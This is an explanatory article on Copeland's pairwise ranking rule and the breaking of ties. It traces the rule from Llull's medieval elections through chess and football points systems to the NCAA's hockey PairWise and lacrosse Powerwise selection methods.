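# Copeland's Rule and the Breaking of Ties in Pairwise Rankings, from Elections to College Football

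## Copeland scores and the two kinds of tie

Copeland's rule ranks candidates in an election, or teams in a competition, by how many one-against-one contests each of them wins. Each candidate faces every other, earning one point for a win and usually half a point for a tied contest, and the candidate with the most points comes first. The rule belongs to social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. It is named after Arthur Copeland, who presented it at the University of Michigan in 1951. Sports leagues have used much the same scoring since the nineteenth century. The conferences of American college football, which are groups of teams that compete for a shared title, also rank their members by wins and losses.

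The rule is simple enough to work out by hand, but ties are its weak point. A single contest may end in a tie, and several competitors may finish with the same total.

### From results to a score

A *pairwise contest* compares two competitors alone, as a game does in sport. An election needs no separate vote for each contest, because ranked ballots already contain the results. A voter who ranks A first, B second and C third prefers A to B, A to C and B to C. To decide between A and B, the counter tallies how many ballots place A above B and how many place B above A. The candidate with more ballots wins, and the difference is the *margin*. With n candidates there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four candidates give six contests and sixteen give 120. The results go into a square table with a row and a column for each candidate.

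Reading along a candidate's row gives the *Copeland score*, which has two usual forms. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008), in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*, give the more familiar one: a point for each contest won, nothing for each one lost, half a point for each one tied. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, subtracts losses from wins and leaves ties out altogether. If a competitor has W wins, T ties and L losses against n − 1 opponents, then W + T + L = n − 1, and so

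W − L = 2(W + T/2) − (n − 1).

Doubling every score and then subtracting the same number from each leaves the order unchanged, so the two forms give the same ranking in a *round robin*, a competition in which every pair meets. If some pairs never meet, the number to subtract can differ between competitors, and the two forms can disagree. For example, a team with five wins and two losses ranks ahead of a team with three wins and no losses if only wins count, but the two teams are level on wins minus losses.

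Giving half a point for a tie is a convention. Faliszewski and colleagues let the *tie value*, written α, be any number from 0 to 1, and more recent work such as *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) uses the same notation.

### An election with four candidates

Suppose five voters rank four candidates. Two of them rank A-B-C-D, two rank B-C-D-A, and one ranks D-A-B-C. In the contest between A and B, the two A-B-C-D voters and the lone D-A-B-C voter all place A higher, so A wins 3–2. The same three voters place A above C, which is another 3–2 win. Against D, though, A has only the two A-B-C-D voters and loses 2–3. The other three contests go the same way, by counting, and the full table looks like this:

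| | v. A | v. B | v. C | v. D | Wins | Losses | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3–2 | 3–2 | 2–3 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 2–3 | – | 5–0 | 4–1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| C | 2–3 | 0–5 | – | 4–1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| D | 3–2 | 1–4 | 1–4 | – | 1 | 2 | −1 |

With five voters who each rank every candidate, no pairwise contest can be tied, so a candidate's Copeland score is its number of wins. A and B tie for first with 2 points each, and C and D have 1 each.

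A *Condorcet winner* is a competitor who beats every other competitor in pairwise contests. The term is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician who held that such a candidate ought to win. There can be at most one, since two of them would each have to beat the other. This election has none, because A loses to D, B loses to A, C loses to both A and B, and D loses to both B and C. A Condorcet winner scores n − 1, while every other candidate has lost at least once and so scores at most n − 2. Copeland's rule therefore always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists.

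The obstacle here is a *cycle*, in which A beats B, B beats D, and D beats A. Another cycle runs through C, since A beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. Every ballot ranks the candidates consistently from best to worst, yet the majority preferences form a cycle. Condorcet published this observation in 1785. Because of such cycles, a group cannot rely on finding a candidate who beats all the others.

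The margin of a win doesn't affect the Copeland score, so B's 5–0 win over C counts the same as A's 3–2 win over B. Grossi illustrates this with an example from the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin, a stylised American presidential election with 100,000 voters and four candidates. Gore beats Bush and Buchanan by 51% to 49% each and beats Nader by 98% to 2%, so Gore is the Condorcet winner with a Copeland score of 3. Bush loses narrowly to Gore but beats Nader by 98% to 2% and Buchanan by 99% to 1%, for a score of 2. Adding up each candidate's votes instead of wins puts Bush ahead of Gore, by 246,000 to 200,000. This sum is the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower, and it elects Bush.

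If a large majority shows strong feeling, or is strong evidence about who is better, then Copeland's rule loses valuable information by ignoring the majority's size. But Bush's large totals come mostly from the presence of two weak opponents, and Gore would beat Bush in a head-to-head vote whether or not Nader and Buchanan were running.

### League tables

A league table uses the same calculation with games in place of ballot counts, ranking teams by their wins plus some credit for draws. A chess tournament that awards one point for a win and half a point for a draw produces exact Copeland scores. English football's old system of two points for a win and one for a draw doubles those scores, which removes the fractions without changing the order.

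Most football leagues differ from elections in that each pair meets twice and the table adds up games rather than pairs. A club that wins one of its two meetings with a rival and draws the other takes three of the four points available, whereas in an election it would simply have won the pair. If every pair plays once, the difference disappears.

### Where the rule comes from

Ramon Llull, a Catalan philosopher and missionary born around 1232, gave his clearest statement of the point count in the *Artifitium electionis personarum*. *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems* (Hägele and Pukelsheim 2001), an edition and translation of the three texts in which he describes elections, dates it to between 1274 and 1283. Popular accounts often trace the rule to a treatise he wrote in 1299, but that date seems to belong to a different method.

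Llull had in mind the election of a church official by sixteen electors who were also the candidates. Two of them leave the hall, and the others state on oath which of the two is worthier. Whoever gets more votes receives a dot beside his letter in a chart of all 120 pairs. They repeat this for every pair, and the person with the most dots wins. Nobody fills in a ranking, so an elector could in principle prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Hägele and Pukelsheim estimate that at five to ten minutes a pair the election would have taken ten to twenty hours, and they suspect this is why Llull later looked for a shorter method.

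The 1299 text, *De arte eleccionis*, has the shorter procedure. The winner of each comparison faces the next candidate, and the winner of the last comparison is elected, which takes fifteen comparisons for sixteen people. This is not Copeland's rule, and it can give a bad result when there is a cycle. If the candidates in the four-candidate election above are compared in the order A, B, C, D, then A beats B and C but loses to D, so D is elected, although B and C would each beat D by 4–1. In the order D, A, B, C, the winner is B. McLean, Lorrey and Colomer, in *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*, agree that the earlier text contains the Copeland rule, and they take Llull's change of method as a sign that he never discovered cycles. That inference seems fair, though it is not certain.

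Copeland could not have read the *Artifitium*, because scholars learned of its one surviving manuscript only in 1959. He presented his own version in *A Reasonable Social Welfare Function* (1951), a mimeographed paper for a Michigan seminar on the uses of mathematics in the social sciences, which he never published.

Between the two, chess players and football administrators arrived at the same arithmetic for practical reasons. According to the results archive OlimpBase, drawn games at the Paris chess tournament of 1867 did not count and the players did not replay them. The organisers of a tournament in Dundee that September wanted to avoid the trouble this had caused. In a passage from the British Chess Association's report, reprinted by the chess historian Edward Winter, they decided that ten competitors would each play every other once and that a draw would count as half a game for each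 player. The top three at Dundee formed a cycle, in which Steinitz beat Neumann, Neumann beat De Vere, and De Vere beat Steinitz.

The English Football League began its first season in 1888 without having decided how to rank its clubs. For weeks newspapers printed tables on whatever principle they liked. Some followed the example of cricket, where the simplest county tables used wins minus losses. On 21 November the clubs voted six to four to award two points for a win and one for a draw, according to *How the Points System Came into Being*. The four clubs that voted against wanted to count only wins. A Lancashire newspaper remarked that the new system was the chess count without the half-games.

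### A level contest and a level total

"Tie" can mean that a contest between two competitors ended level or that two competitors have the same overall score. Distinguishing the two avoids confusion later. The Victorian press also used one word for both. In April 1888 a newspaper explaining the new league's rules used "draw" to mean "two clubs having made the same number of wins".

A *pairwise tie* is a single contest that ends level, such as a drawn game or a vote with equal numbers on each side. It fills one cell of the table, and we must decide how much it is worth before adding up the row. A *score tie* occurs when two or more competitors have the same Copeland score or the same record. It appears only after the rows are added up, and breaking it requires a further reason to rank one competitor above another.

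A score tie and a level contest can each occur without the other. The four-candidate election has a score tie at the top but no level contests. Conversely, if A ties with B, A beats C and C beats B, then A scores 1½, C scores 1 and B scores ½, so no two candidates share a place. McLean and colleagues write that exactly two candidates cannot share the top Copeland score unless some pair is level. That is true with three candidates, where decisive contests give either one clear winner or a three-way tie, but false with four, as the election above shows. It is also false for the nine candidates they were discussing. If five more candidates who lose to all of A, B, C and D join the four-candidate election, A and B still lead together, with 7 points each.

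Pairwise ties become rare as the number of voters grows, because two large piles of ballots are unlikely to be exactly equal. A larger electorate does not help with score ties, however. If each of the five voters were replaced by a hundred with the same preferences, A would beat B by 300 to 200 instead of 3 to 2, every other margin would grow in proportion, and the scores would still be 2, 2, 1 and 1. Score ties like this come from the pattern of wins and are common enough to need their own rule.

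Most of the older rule-makers had one rule for a tied pair and another for tied totals. In the *Artifitium*, both candidates in a tied pair earn a dot, while candidates with equal totals leave the hall together for a new vote, and lots are drawn if that fails. The Football League gave each club a point for a draw and separated clubs level on points by goal average. Llull's 1299 text has no rule for a tied pair, which Hägele and Pukelsheim call a fatal omission because only one of the two candidates can remain in the contest.

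The two rules affect each other, because the value of a tied contest counts toward the totals. Chess Scotland's *Dundee 1867* gives the tournament table, in which Neumann won seven games, drew one and lost one, for 7½ points, and Steinitz won seven and lost two, for 7. The new half point for a draw gave Neumann first place outright. Under the Paris practice, the two men would have tied on seven wins, and Steinitz had won the game between them.

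## What a tied contest is worth

If a competitor wins W contests and ties T, and each tie earns α, the competitor's score is

W + αT.

Faliszewski and colleagues call this family of rules Copeland^α, where α is the value of a tie, from 0 to 1. A league that gives three points for a win and one for a draw has a tie value of 1/3, since only the ratio of draw points to win points affects the ranking.

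| Tie value α | Points for a win, tie and loss | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–0–0 | Some writers on voting, who also call it Copeland's rule |
| 1/3 | 3–1–0 | Most football leagues today, and the group stage of the World Cup |
| 1/2 | 2–1–0 or 1–½–0 | The standard Copeland rule, chess, and football leagues before they moved to three points |
| 1 | 1–1–0 | Ramon Llull, in the *Artifitium* |

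A candidate who beats every other candidate, called a Condorcet winner, comes first whatever a tie is worth. When there is no such candidate, the value of a tie can decide the election.

### How the tie value can pick the winner

The four-candidate election above had five voters. Suppose ten people vote instead, two for each of the original ballots, and a fifth candidate, X, joins. One voter in each pair ranks X first and the other ranks X last, so X ties 5–5 with each of the others. The results among the original four don't change, so A and B still win two contests each, and C and D still win one each. X scores 4α, A and B score 2 + α, and C and D score 1 + α.

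| α | X | A and B | C and D | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | A and B |
| 1/3 | 1⅓ | 2⅓ | 1⅓ | A and B |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2½ | 1½ | A and B |
| 2/3 | 2⅔ | 2⅔ | 1⅔ | A, B and X |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | X |

X goes from last place to first as α rises, even though no ballot changes. The crossing point is α = 2/3, where 4α = 2 + α. More generally, if one competitor has more wins and another has more ties, they have equal scores when α equals the difference in wins divided by the difference in ties.

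The 2018–19 Premier League title depended on the value of a draw. Manchester City won 32 games and drew 2, and Liverpool won 30 and drew 7. City had two more wins and Liverpool had five more draws, so City would finish first if a draw was worth less than 2/5 of a win, and Liverpool if it was worth more. With three points for a win, City took the title by 98 points to 97. Under the old two points, Liverpool would have won it by 67 to 66. Szczecinski (2023), in *Why winning a soccer game is worth 5 points*, recalculated the tables for the seasons from 1995–96 to 2018–19 and found that this was the only champion the old system would have changed, though it would also have changed the top six in two seasons and the bottom three in three. The teams played those seasons under the three-point rule and might have played differently under another.

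Because α can matter this much, the organisers need to set it before anyone votes or plays. *How Hard Is It to Control an Election by Breaking Ties?* (2013) points out that anyone who sets it afterwards can look for a value that makes their preferred candidate or team win. The value also affects how hard it is to compute a successful manipulation, or to work out who can still finish first.

### How often contests end level

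If every voter ranks all the candidates without ties, each voter backs one side in every pairwise contest, so a contest can be tied only when the number of voters is even. With an odd number, every value of α gives the same result. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (2025) uses this fact to extend a proof to the whole family of Copeland rules.

Even numbers bring a real chance of ties in small groups. If each of N voters is equally likely to prefer either candidate, the probability of a tie is the number of ways to split the voters in half, divided by the number of ways they can vote:

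C(N, N/2) / 2^N ≈ √(2/(πN)).

The chance of a tie is then about 25% for 10 voters, 8% for 100, and 2.5% for 1,000. Quadrupling the electorate roughly halves the chance. Five candidates make ten pairwise contests, so 10 such voters would produce two or three ties on average.

Voters who choose by fair coin flip produce close to the highest chance of a tie, because any general lean towards one candidate makes a tie less likely. If each of 100 voters independently has a 60% chance of preferring A to B, instead of 50%, the chance that A and B tie drops from 8% to about 1%.

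Llull's elections were small enough for ties to be a practical problem. In the *Artifitium*, two of the sixteen electors sit out each comparison. If the other fourteen voted by coin toss, they would tie about 21% of the time, or in roughly 25 of the 120 comparisons. In his novel *Blaquerna*, Llull insists on an odd number of electors, perhaps to avoid ties. Hägele and Pukelsheim explain that ties are still possible, because candidates don't vote on their own comparisons. The candidates are the seven electors and two outsiders, so only six people vote when an elector faces an outsider, which happens in 14 of the 36 comparisons.

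An odd number of voters also doesn't prevent ties if voters may rank candidates equally. If one of three voters is indifferent between A and B and the other two disagree, the contest is a tie. *Modeling Single-Peakedness for Votes with Ties* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2016) extends Copeland^α to ballots that allow equal rankings.

Ties are far more common in association football than in large elections. Around a quarter of games end in a draw, whatever the size of the league, so the number of points a league gives for a draw affects its table every season.

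### Half a win

The simplest argument for α = 1/2 is that a tie favours neither side, so the two should share the point. Every contest is then worth one point in total, whether or not it has a winner. Sharing the point also gives each side what it would get on average if a coin toss settled the tie, without the luck. *Alternative ranking measures to predict international football results* (2024) lists random assignment among the ways statisticians have handled draws, along with a full win for both teams, half a win each and no win for either.

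Replaying a drawn game favors the stronger player more than awarding half a point each does. According to *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (Edwards, 2025), chess players in the early nineteenth century regarded draws as inconclusive and played again. If the stronger player wins 50% of games, draws 30% and loses 20%, then replaying a draw until someone wins gives that player a 0.5/0.7, or about 71%, chance of winning the point.

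One half is also the only value for which counting successes and counting failures must give the same ranking. We could rank teams by losses plus α for each draw, with the smallest total first. Since W + T + L is the same for every team in a completed round robin, this gives the same order as ranking by

W + (1 − α)T.

Counting a draw as a third of a loss is the same as counting it as two-thirds of a win. Szczecinski's example is the 2002–03 Premier League, in which West Ham (10 wins, 12 draws, 16 losses) went down with 42 points and Leeds (14 wins, 5 draws, 19 losses) stayed up with 47. If the league had ranked teams by losses plus a third of draws, Leeds would have had 20⅔ and West Ham 20, and Leeds would have gone down instead. Szczecinski suggests using wins to pick the best teams and losses to pick the worst. That is a sensible reading of the model, though clubs might find two tables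 hard to accept. If a draw counted as half a win, and so half a loss, the two tables would give the same order.

There is a statistical argument too. In a model that the statistician Roger Davidson published in 1970, each player i has a strength πᵢ, and the chances that i wins, that j wins and that they draw are in the ratio

πᵢ : πⱼ : ν√(πᵢπⱼ),

where ν controls how common draws are. A win contributes the winner's full strength to the likelihood of the results, and a draw contributes the square root of each player's strength, which amounts to half a win for each. Edwards notes that when every pair plays equally often, the estimated strengths come out in the same order as the scores with draws at one half.

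That result depends on the square root, which is an assumption about how draws happen. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* shows that if each team has its own tendency to draw, other points systems fit just as well as counting a draw as half a win. Edwards has a different objection. If one player beats another 48–24 with no draws, Davidson's method makes the winner twice as strong. If the same score comes from 32 wins, 8 losses and 32 draws, the method makes the winner four times as strong, even though the draws suggest that the two are closer. Edwards would assume that a draw is worth half a win, rather than derive this from the model, then estimate strengths from the scores, and only then estimate how often players draw.

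### Full credit or none

When two candidates tied, Llull gave each a full dot. Hägele and Pukelsheim connect this with his belief that one of the two must truly be worthier. If the electors cannot tell which, both keep a claim to the place and neither falls behind the rest of the field. In modern terms, a tie is evidence that a candidate can hold off a rival.

With α = 1 the score is W + T = (n − 1) − L, so Llull's rule ranks candidates by fewest defeats. A candidate who never loses is therefore among the winners, which is attractive if the aim is to avoid electing someone whom a majority would replace. In the ten-voter election above, A loses to D and B loses to A, but no majority prefers anyone to X.

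On the other hand, a candidate can win under Llull's rule without beating anybody. Suppose P beats three rivals and ties with X, while X ties with everyone. Both score 4, although P did better than X against the three rivals and tied with X head to head. Counting a tie as less than 1 point puts P ahead.

A tie value of 0 has the opposite fault of treating a tie as a loss. X would finish last in the ten-voter election without losing a contest. The argument for a value of 0 is strongest in sport, where organisers may want to reward teams for trying to win. A team that is level near the end of a game has nothing to lose by attacking, since a draw and a defeat are worth the same. Values between 0 and 1/2 are a compromise that still rewards a draw but makes two draws worth less than a win and a loss.

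### What football chose, and why

*How the Points System Came into Being* describes two of the tables that newspapers printed before the Football League's vote of November 1888. The *Lancashire Evening Post*, on the word of a committee member, ranked clubs by most wins and used draws only to separate clubs with the same number of wins. The *Sheffield Independent* ranked clubs by fewest losses, then by most wins. Once all clubs have played the same number of games, these rankings match Copeland^α with α just above 0 for the Lancashire table and just below 1 for the Sheffield table.

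The League counted a draw as half a win. The 1888 Letter's *The Football League 1888-89* records that West Bromwich Albion led the clubs that wanted to count only wins. The decision applied only to that season, but a sub-committee later kept the system and wrote it into the rules. The *Lancashire Evening Post* praised the system for its simplicity, which seems to have mattered more than any theory of what a draw shows about the two teams.

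The move to three points for a win had a clearer purpose, which was to encourage attacking play. England's League introduced it in 1981–82, when crowds were shrinking, and most other European leagues followed in the 1990s. A win and a loss had been worth two points, the same as two draws, but are now worth three.

The change probably reduced draws, but not by much. In the top divisions of 24 countries, draws fell from about 29% of games in the ten seasons before the change to about 25% in the ten seasons after. *Incentives and Outcomes in a Strategic Setting* (2010), by the economist Giancarlo Moschini, covers 35 countries over 30 years and also finds fewer draws, along with more goals. But *Assessing an experimental rule change in the pay-offs* (2024), a review of this research, notes that about a fifth of the leagues in Moschini's data show no significant effect on draws or goals. Work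 on Spain found more foul play but no change in draws or goals.

Studies of the three-point rule in Germany have reached different results with different methods. Lee and Parinduri (2013), in *Does the Three-Point Rule Make Soccer More Exciting?*, looked for a sudden jump in Bundesliga results when the rule changed in 1995 and found no evidence that games became more decisive. An earlier study, which used German cup matches as a comparison, did find fewer draws in the league. Lee and Parinduri's approach could easily miss a gradual change in tactics, so their result doesn't rule out a slow decline in draws.

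One explanation for the weak effect is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Under the old system, a team in a level game could gain one point by scoring or lose one by conceding. Awarding three points for a win raised the possible gain to two. By a typical estimate, people accept a 50-50 gamble only when the possible gain is a bit more than twice the possible loss, so the extra point may have been slightly too small to make teams take more risks.

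Ireland tried a more elaborate system in 1981–82 to encourage visiting teams to attack. Home teams earned three points for a win and one for a draw, while visitors earned four and two. *Assessing an experimental rule change in the pay-offs* compares 1,324 matches over six seasons and finds that the scheme did not reduce draws. Home teams scored slightly more, but visitors did not. The scheme had only doubled the visitors' points, so an away draw was still worth half an away win and their balance of risk and reward was the same as before.

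Szczecinski turns the question round and asks what a draw should be worth, given how games actually end. Suppose the better team wins with probability a, draws with probability c and loses with probability b, whichever two teams are playing. The team most likely to be the best is then the one with the highest W + αT, where

α = ln(c/b) / ln(a/b).

If the better team is as likely to lose as to draw, α is 0, since a draw is then as bad a sign as a loss. For the Premier League, Szczecinski estimates a, c and b at 0.55, 0.26 and 0.20, which makes a draw worth about a quarter of a win. Across eight English, German and Spanish divisions since the mid-1990s, α is 0.21, so if a draw earns one point, a win is worth nearly five. For older English and German seasons, when a win earned two points, α is about zero.

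The model is crude, because it gives the best team the same chance against the second-best as against the worst, and it leaves out home advantage. The estimates also change with the rules. Under a nominal value of 1/2 the estimate was 0, and under 1/3 it is about 1/5, so no league can find a permanently correct value from its past results. Szczecinski recommends first moving to four points for a win, then checking again after about a decade.

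## Contests that were drawn or never played

Organisers who don't want to put a value on a tie can make the teams play on until one wins. American college football has done this since 1996, so its records now contain only wins and losses. In most college sports, though, unplayed games are a bigger problem than ties. A team meets only some of its possible opponents in a season, which leaves much of the pairwise table blank. Some selection systems fill the blanks by using a list of criteria to pick a winner for each pair. Others leave them blank and adjust each team's win total for the strength of its opponents.

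### Playing on until someone wins

A college football game that was level after four quarters used to end there, and both teams' records showed a tie. In 1966, Notre Dame's coach, Ara Parseghian, ran out the clock to keep a 10–10 tie with Michigan State, and the press and fans criticised him. In the 1984 Orange Bowl, top-ranked Nebraska scored a touchdown in the last seconds to trail Miami 31–30. It could then kick for one extra point or try a single play from close range for two. A kick would have tied the game and probably kept Nebraska at the top of the polls, but its coach, Tom Osborne, went for two points and the win, and the play failed. *Kissing ties goodbye* (Johnson, 2007) retells both games as examples of what overtime removed.

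Overtime came to college football's top division from the lower divisions, whose playoffs already used it because "somebody has to move on", as a former chair of the rules committee put it. The first overtime game in the top division was the 1995 Las Vegas Bowl. According to Fox Sports, Toledo and Nevada were tied at 37 and Toledo won with a field goal. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs most American college sport, extended the system to regular-season games in 1996.

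Sports Illustrated's *College football overtime rules explained* describes the current procedure. In each of the first two overtime periods, both teams get one possession, starting 25 yards from the opponent's goal line, and the game ends if one team is ahead at the end of a period. In the second period, a team that scores a touchdown must try for two points instead of kicking. From the third period on, the teams take turns at single two-point plays instead of full possessions until one succeeds and the other fails in the same period.

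The two-point plays are meant to end games sooner. In 2018, Texas A&M and LSU played seven overtimes and about 200 plays in all, which the rules committee thought was too many for the players. The committee had teams exchange two-point plays from the fifth overtime starting in 2019, and from the third starting in 2021. Johnson (2021), in *New football overtime rules displayed this season*, reports that Illinois beat Penn State that October in a record nine overtimes, but with only 37 overtime plays, 14 of them in the last seven periods. Of the 84 overtime games in the NCAA's three divisions up to that weekend, 79 ended within two periods, before the exchange begins.

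Overtime is fairly uncommon. CBS Sports' *Adopting overtime has built 20 years of thrills into college football* (2016) puts the average at about 32 games a year in the top division, a much smaller share of games than end in draws in association football. The value of a tie would therefore matter less in college football than in the Premier League, though one game can still decide a title when a team plays only twelve.

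When every game has a winner, no team has any ties, so the tie value doesn't affect the score. But a win in the ninth overtime then counts as much as a win by forty points, although it is much weaker evidence of which team is better. College ice hockey compromises by splitting the credit for overtime games. Under the rating that the men's game adopted in 2025, an overtime win in the regular season counts as 60% of a win and an overtime loss as 40%, according to Hockey East's *DI Men's Ice Hockey Institutes NPI for Championship Selections* (2025). In the women's game, the figures are 67% and 33% (NCAA, 2025). The men's split is close to a draw worth half a win to each team, except that the winner gets a tenth of a win more and the loser a tenth less.

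### A table that is mostly blank

In a league where every team plays every other, ties are the only pairings without a winner. In college football, most pairs of teams never meet. Burer (2011), in *Robust Rankings for College Football*, counts 120 teams in the top division, each playing about 12 games. If they played only one another, there would be about 720 games for 7,140 possible pairings, or about one in ten. The true share is lower because some of the 12 games are against teams from outside the division.

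The games that do take place are also concentrated within conferences. Park and Newman, in *A network-based ranking system for US college football*, put the share at about 75%, at a time when conferences were groups of a dozen or so colleges. A conference's own table may therefore be fairly full even though very few pairs of teams from different conferences have played.

*The Science and Mythology of Sports Rankings* (Feldman, 2026) gives approximate figures for the 2025–26 season that show how much the share of pairs that met varies between sports. That share is at most a team's number of games divided by its number of possible opponents.

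| Men's sport | Teams | Games per team | Possible pairs | Most pairs that could have met | Pairs with a common opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football (top division) | 136 | 12–13 | 9,180 | about 9% | Medium |
| Basketball | 365 | 31–32 | 66,430 | about 9% | Medium |
| Lacrosse | 77 | 15–16 | 2,926 | about 20% | High |
| Ice hockey | 63 | 35–40 | 1,953 | about 60% | High |

The last column is Feldman's own rough grading. The true shares of pairs that met are lower than those in the table, especially in hockey, where conference rivals play each other several times.

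An unplayed game is harder to score than a tie. Half a point each is a reasonable score for a tie, but an unplayed game provides no evidence about either team. Giving both teams half a point for an unplayed game would treat the best and worst teams in the country as if they had tied whenever they didn't play each other.

### PairWise in college ice hockey

The NCAA men's ice hockey championship had 16 places in 2025. Six went to conference champions, and a committee chose the other ten, known as at-large teams. For many years the committee compared the candidates two at a time. The website USCHO published its own imitation of this process, called the PairWise ranking. USCHO's *The NPI is going to replace the PairWise* (2025) traces the name to three self-described "stat geeks" from the University of Minnesota who later founded the site.

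PairWise is Copeland's rule with a different way of deciding each contest, and a team's score is the number of comparisons it wins. The criteria appear in the manual for the 2025 championship, which NCAA (2024) issued for the method's last season in the men's game:

- The team with the higher Rating Percentage Index (RPI) gets one point. The RPI is 25% the team's own winning percentage, 21% its opponents' and 54% its opponents' opponents'.
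- The team with the better record against common opponents gets one point.
- The team that won more of their head-to-head games gets a point for each net win, so winning three out of four earns two points.

The team with more points wins the comparison, and the RPI may break a tie. The manual also lists a bonus for quality wins and a weighting for home and away games, but USCHO's version awards points only for the three criteria above. USCHO also uses the RPI to separate teams with tied scores in the final ranking.

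The RPI is therefore more powerful than one criterion in three. Take the team with the lower RPI, and let h be its net number of head-to-head wins over the other. Let c be 1, 0 or −1 according to whether its record against common opponents is better, equal or worse. The other team already has the RPI point and wins if the points are level, so the lower-rated team wins the comparison only if

h + c ≥ 2.

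If two teams have never met, h is zero and the team with the higher RPI always wins the comparison. A single head-to-head win lets the team with the lower RPI win only if it also has the better record against common opponents.

The second use of the RPI, to break ties in the totals, weakens the criteria further. If every comparison followed the RPI, n teams would score n − 1, n − 2 and so on down to 0, with no ties. If only one comparison goes the other way, with the fifth team beating the second, the second team loses a point and ties the third, and the fifth gains a point and ties the fourth. The RPI then breaks both ties and restores the original order. A single upset changes the ranking only if the two teams were next to each other in the RPI order, though several upsets together can have a larger effect.

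This happened in the 2025 women's tournament. The women's committee had replaced the RPI with a newer rating, the NCAA Power Index (NPI), but kept the other two criteria. St. Lawrence had a higher NPI than Clarkson, but Clarkson had the better of their head-to-head games and a slightly better record against common opponents. PairWise therefore ranked Clarkson eighth and St. Lawrence ninth. Both teams got in, but if an unexpected conference champion had taken one of the places, St. Lawrence would have been the team left out (NCAA 2025).

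Whether that would have been unfair depends on what the criteria are for. Clarkson had beaten its rival on the ice, which many people regard as the best reason to rank one team above another. The committee's report counters that the rating already includes every game. Counting the head-to-head games again as a separate criterion gives them extra weight.

The men's committee dropped PairWise for the 2025–26 season and now ranks teams directly by the NPI. An NCAA oversight committee had approved the change by the end of July 2025 (NCAA, 2025), and the hockey committee settled the formula in September. The women's committee recommended the same move from 1 October, after 32 of the 33 programmes that voted in a coaches' association poll supported it.

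The NPI is 25% winning percentage and 75% strength of schedule, with adjustments for overtime, home and away games and quality wins. A team's rating depends on its opponents' ratings, which depend on their own opponents' ratings, so the calculation starts from initial values and repeats until the ratings stop changing.

The committee's chair, Tim Troville, said there was "virtually no difference" over the last four seasons in which teams would have qualified, though some seedings moved slightly. The women's committee also found that selecting by the NPI alone would have produced the same teams in each of the previous four years. This is unsurprising, since the other criteria could seldom overturn the rating.

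The NCAA says in its statement that PairWise came into use in 2013–14, while USCHO reports nearly three decades of use. The NCAA's date is probably when the last version began, since USCHO records that the home and away weights and the quality-win bonus were introduced that season.

### Powerwise in college lacrosse

The hockey committee moved away from pairwise comparisons in the same year that Feldman and Bomparola (2025) proposed them for men's lacrosse. *Introducing Powerwise (PWR)* describes their system for choosing at-large teams, which they designed with a committee of coaches. The coaches wanted results on the field to count for more than formulas, and they distrusted the RPI. Feldman and Bomparola illustrate the problem with Hampton, which lost all 13 of its games in 2024 and ranked 76th of 77. If Hampton had joined the much stronger Atlantic Coast Conference and still lost every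 game, its RPI would have risen from 0.318 to 0.505, and it would have ranked 38th.

Powerwise compares each of the 77 teams with the other 76 and gives a point for each comparison won. The criteria form a strict order, and the next one matters only if the one before has not decided the pair:

1. The better head-to-head record wins.
2. If the teams never met or are level, the better winning percentage against common opponents wins.
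3. If that is also level, or there are no common opponents, the higher Power Rating wins.

The Power Rating estimates how many goals better one team is than another on neutral ground. It uses the score of every game, adjusts for home advantage, and ignores any margin beyond seven goals so that teams gain nothing by running up the score.

In the paper's example, Yale gets the point over Brown because it beat Brown. Yale didn't play Delaware, but it gets that point because it went 2–0 against their common opponents and Delaware went 1–1. Yale and Richmond didn't play each other or share an opponent, so Yale gets the point for its higher rating. Head-to-head results settled 14 of Yale's 76 comparisons, common opponents settled 37, and ratings settled 25.

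From 2013 to 2024, results on the field settled 58.6% of comparisons. About 19% of pairs had a decisive head-to-head record and about 53% had a decisive record against common opponents. Presumably many pairs had both, since these figures add up to more than 58.6%. The ratings decided the rest, and they would decide more in a sport with more teams but not more games, such as football.

The strict order has its own weakness because one head-to-head win outranks everything else in the season, even if the winner was at home, won by one goal and then lost to several teams that the loser beat. Feldman acknowledges in the 2026 paper that one game may not outweigh a season's evidence.

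Using percentages can also look odd. If Yale loses twice to Princeton and Canisius loses once, both have a record of 0% against their common opponent, so the rating decides between them. Feldman and Bomparola prefer this to giving Canisius the point for playing Princeton less often. An optional rule ignores common-opponent records based on a single game, on the grounds that one result is mostly chance.

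Powerwise produces many score ties, which the paper lists among its limitations. In the 2024 ranking, Johns Hopkins and Penn State each had 69 points, Denver and Georgetown 67, and Cornell and Princeton 66. Lower down, Manhattan, Marist, Merrimack and Siena all had 21. PairWise stays close to a single ranking because the rating decides most of its comparisons. In Powerwise, results on the field decide more than half of the comparisons, and those results often form cycles.

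To break a score tie among up to four teams, Powerwise first uses the comparisons among the tied teams. If two teams are tied, the one that won their comparison ranks higher. If three are tied and one beat both of the others, their records in those comparisons set the order. If each won one and lost one, Powerwise orders them by Power Rating. Four tied teams go through the same steps, splitting into smaller groups where their records differ. With more than four, Powerwise goes straight to the Power Rating. The paper's list for four teams includes a case where two teams are 3–0 and two are 0–3, which is impossible because one of the 3–0 teams would have lost its comparison with the other.

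The paper compares Powerwise's at-large picks with the committee's over ten seasons. They differ on 13 places, spread over seven seasons:

| Season | Powerwise would have picked | The committee picked |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Yale | Harvard |
| 2015 | Cornell, Hofstra | Ohio State, Brown |
| 2016 | Villanova, Stony Brook | Johns Hopkins, Navy |
| 2017 | Duke | North Carolina |
| 2018 | Rutgers, Penn State, Bucknell | Syracuse, Virginia, Villanova |
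| 2019 | Cornell, Denver | Notre Dame, Johns Hopkins |
| 2022 | Notre Dame, Duke | Cornell, Brown |

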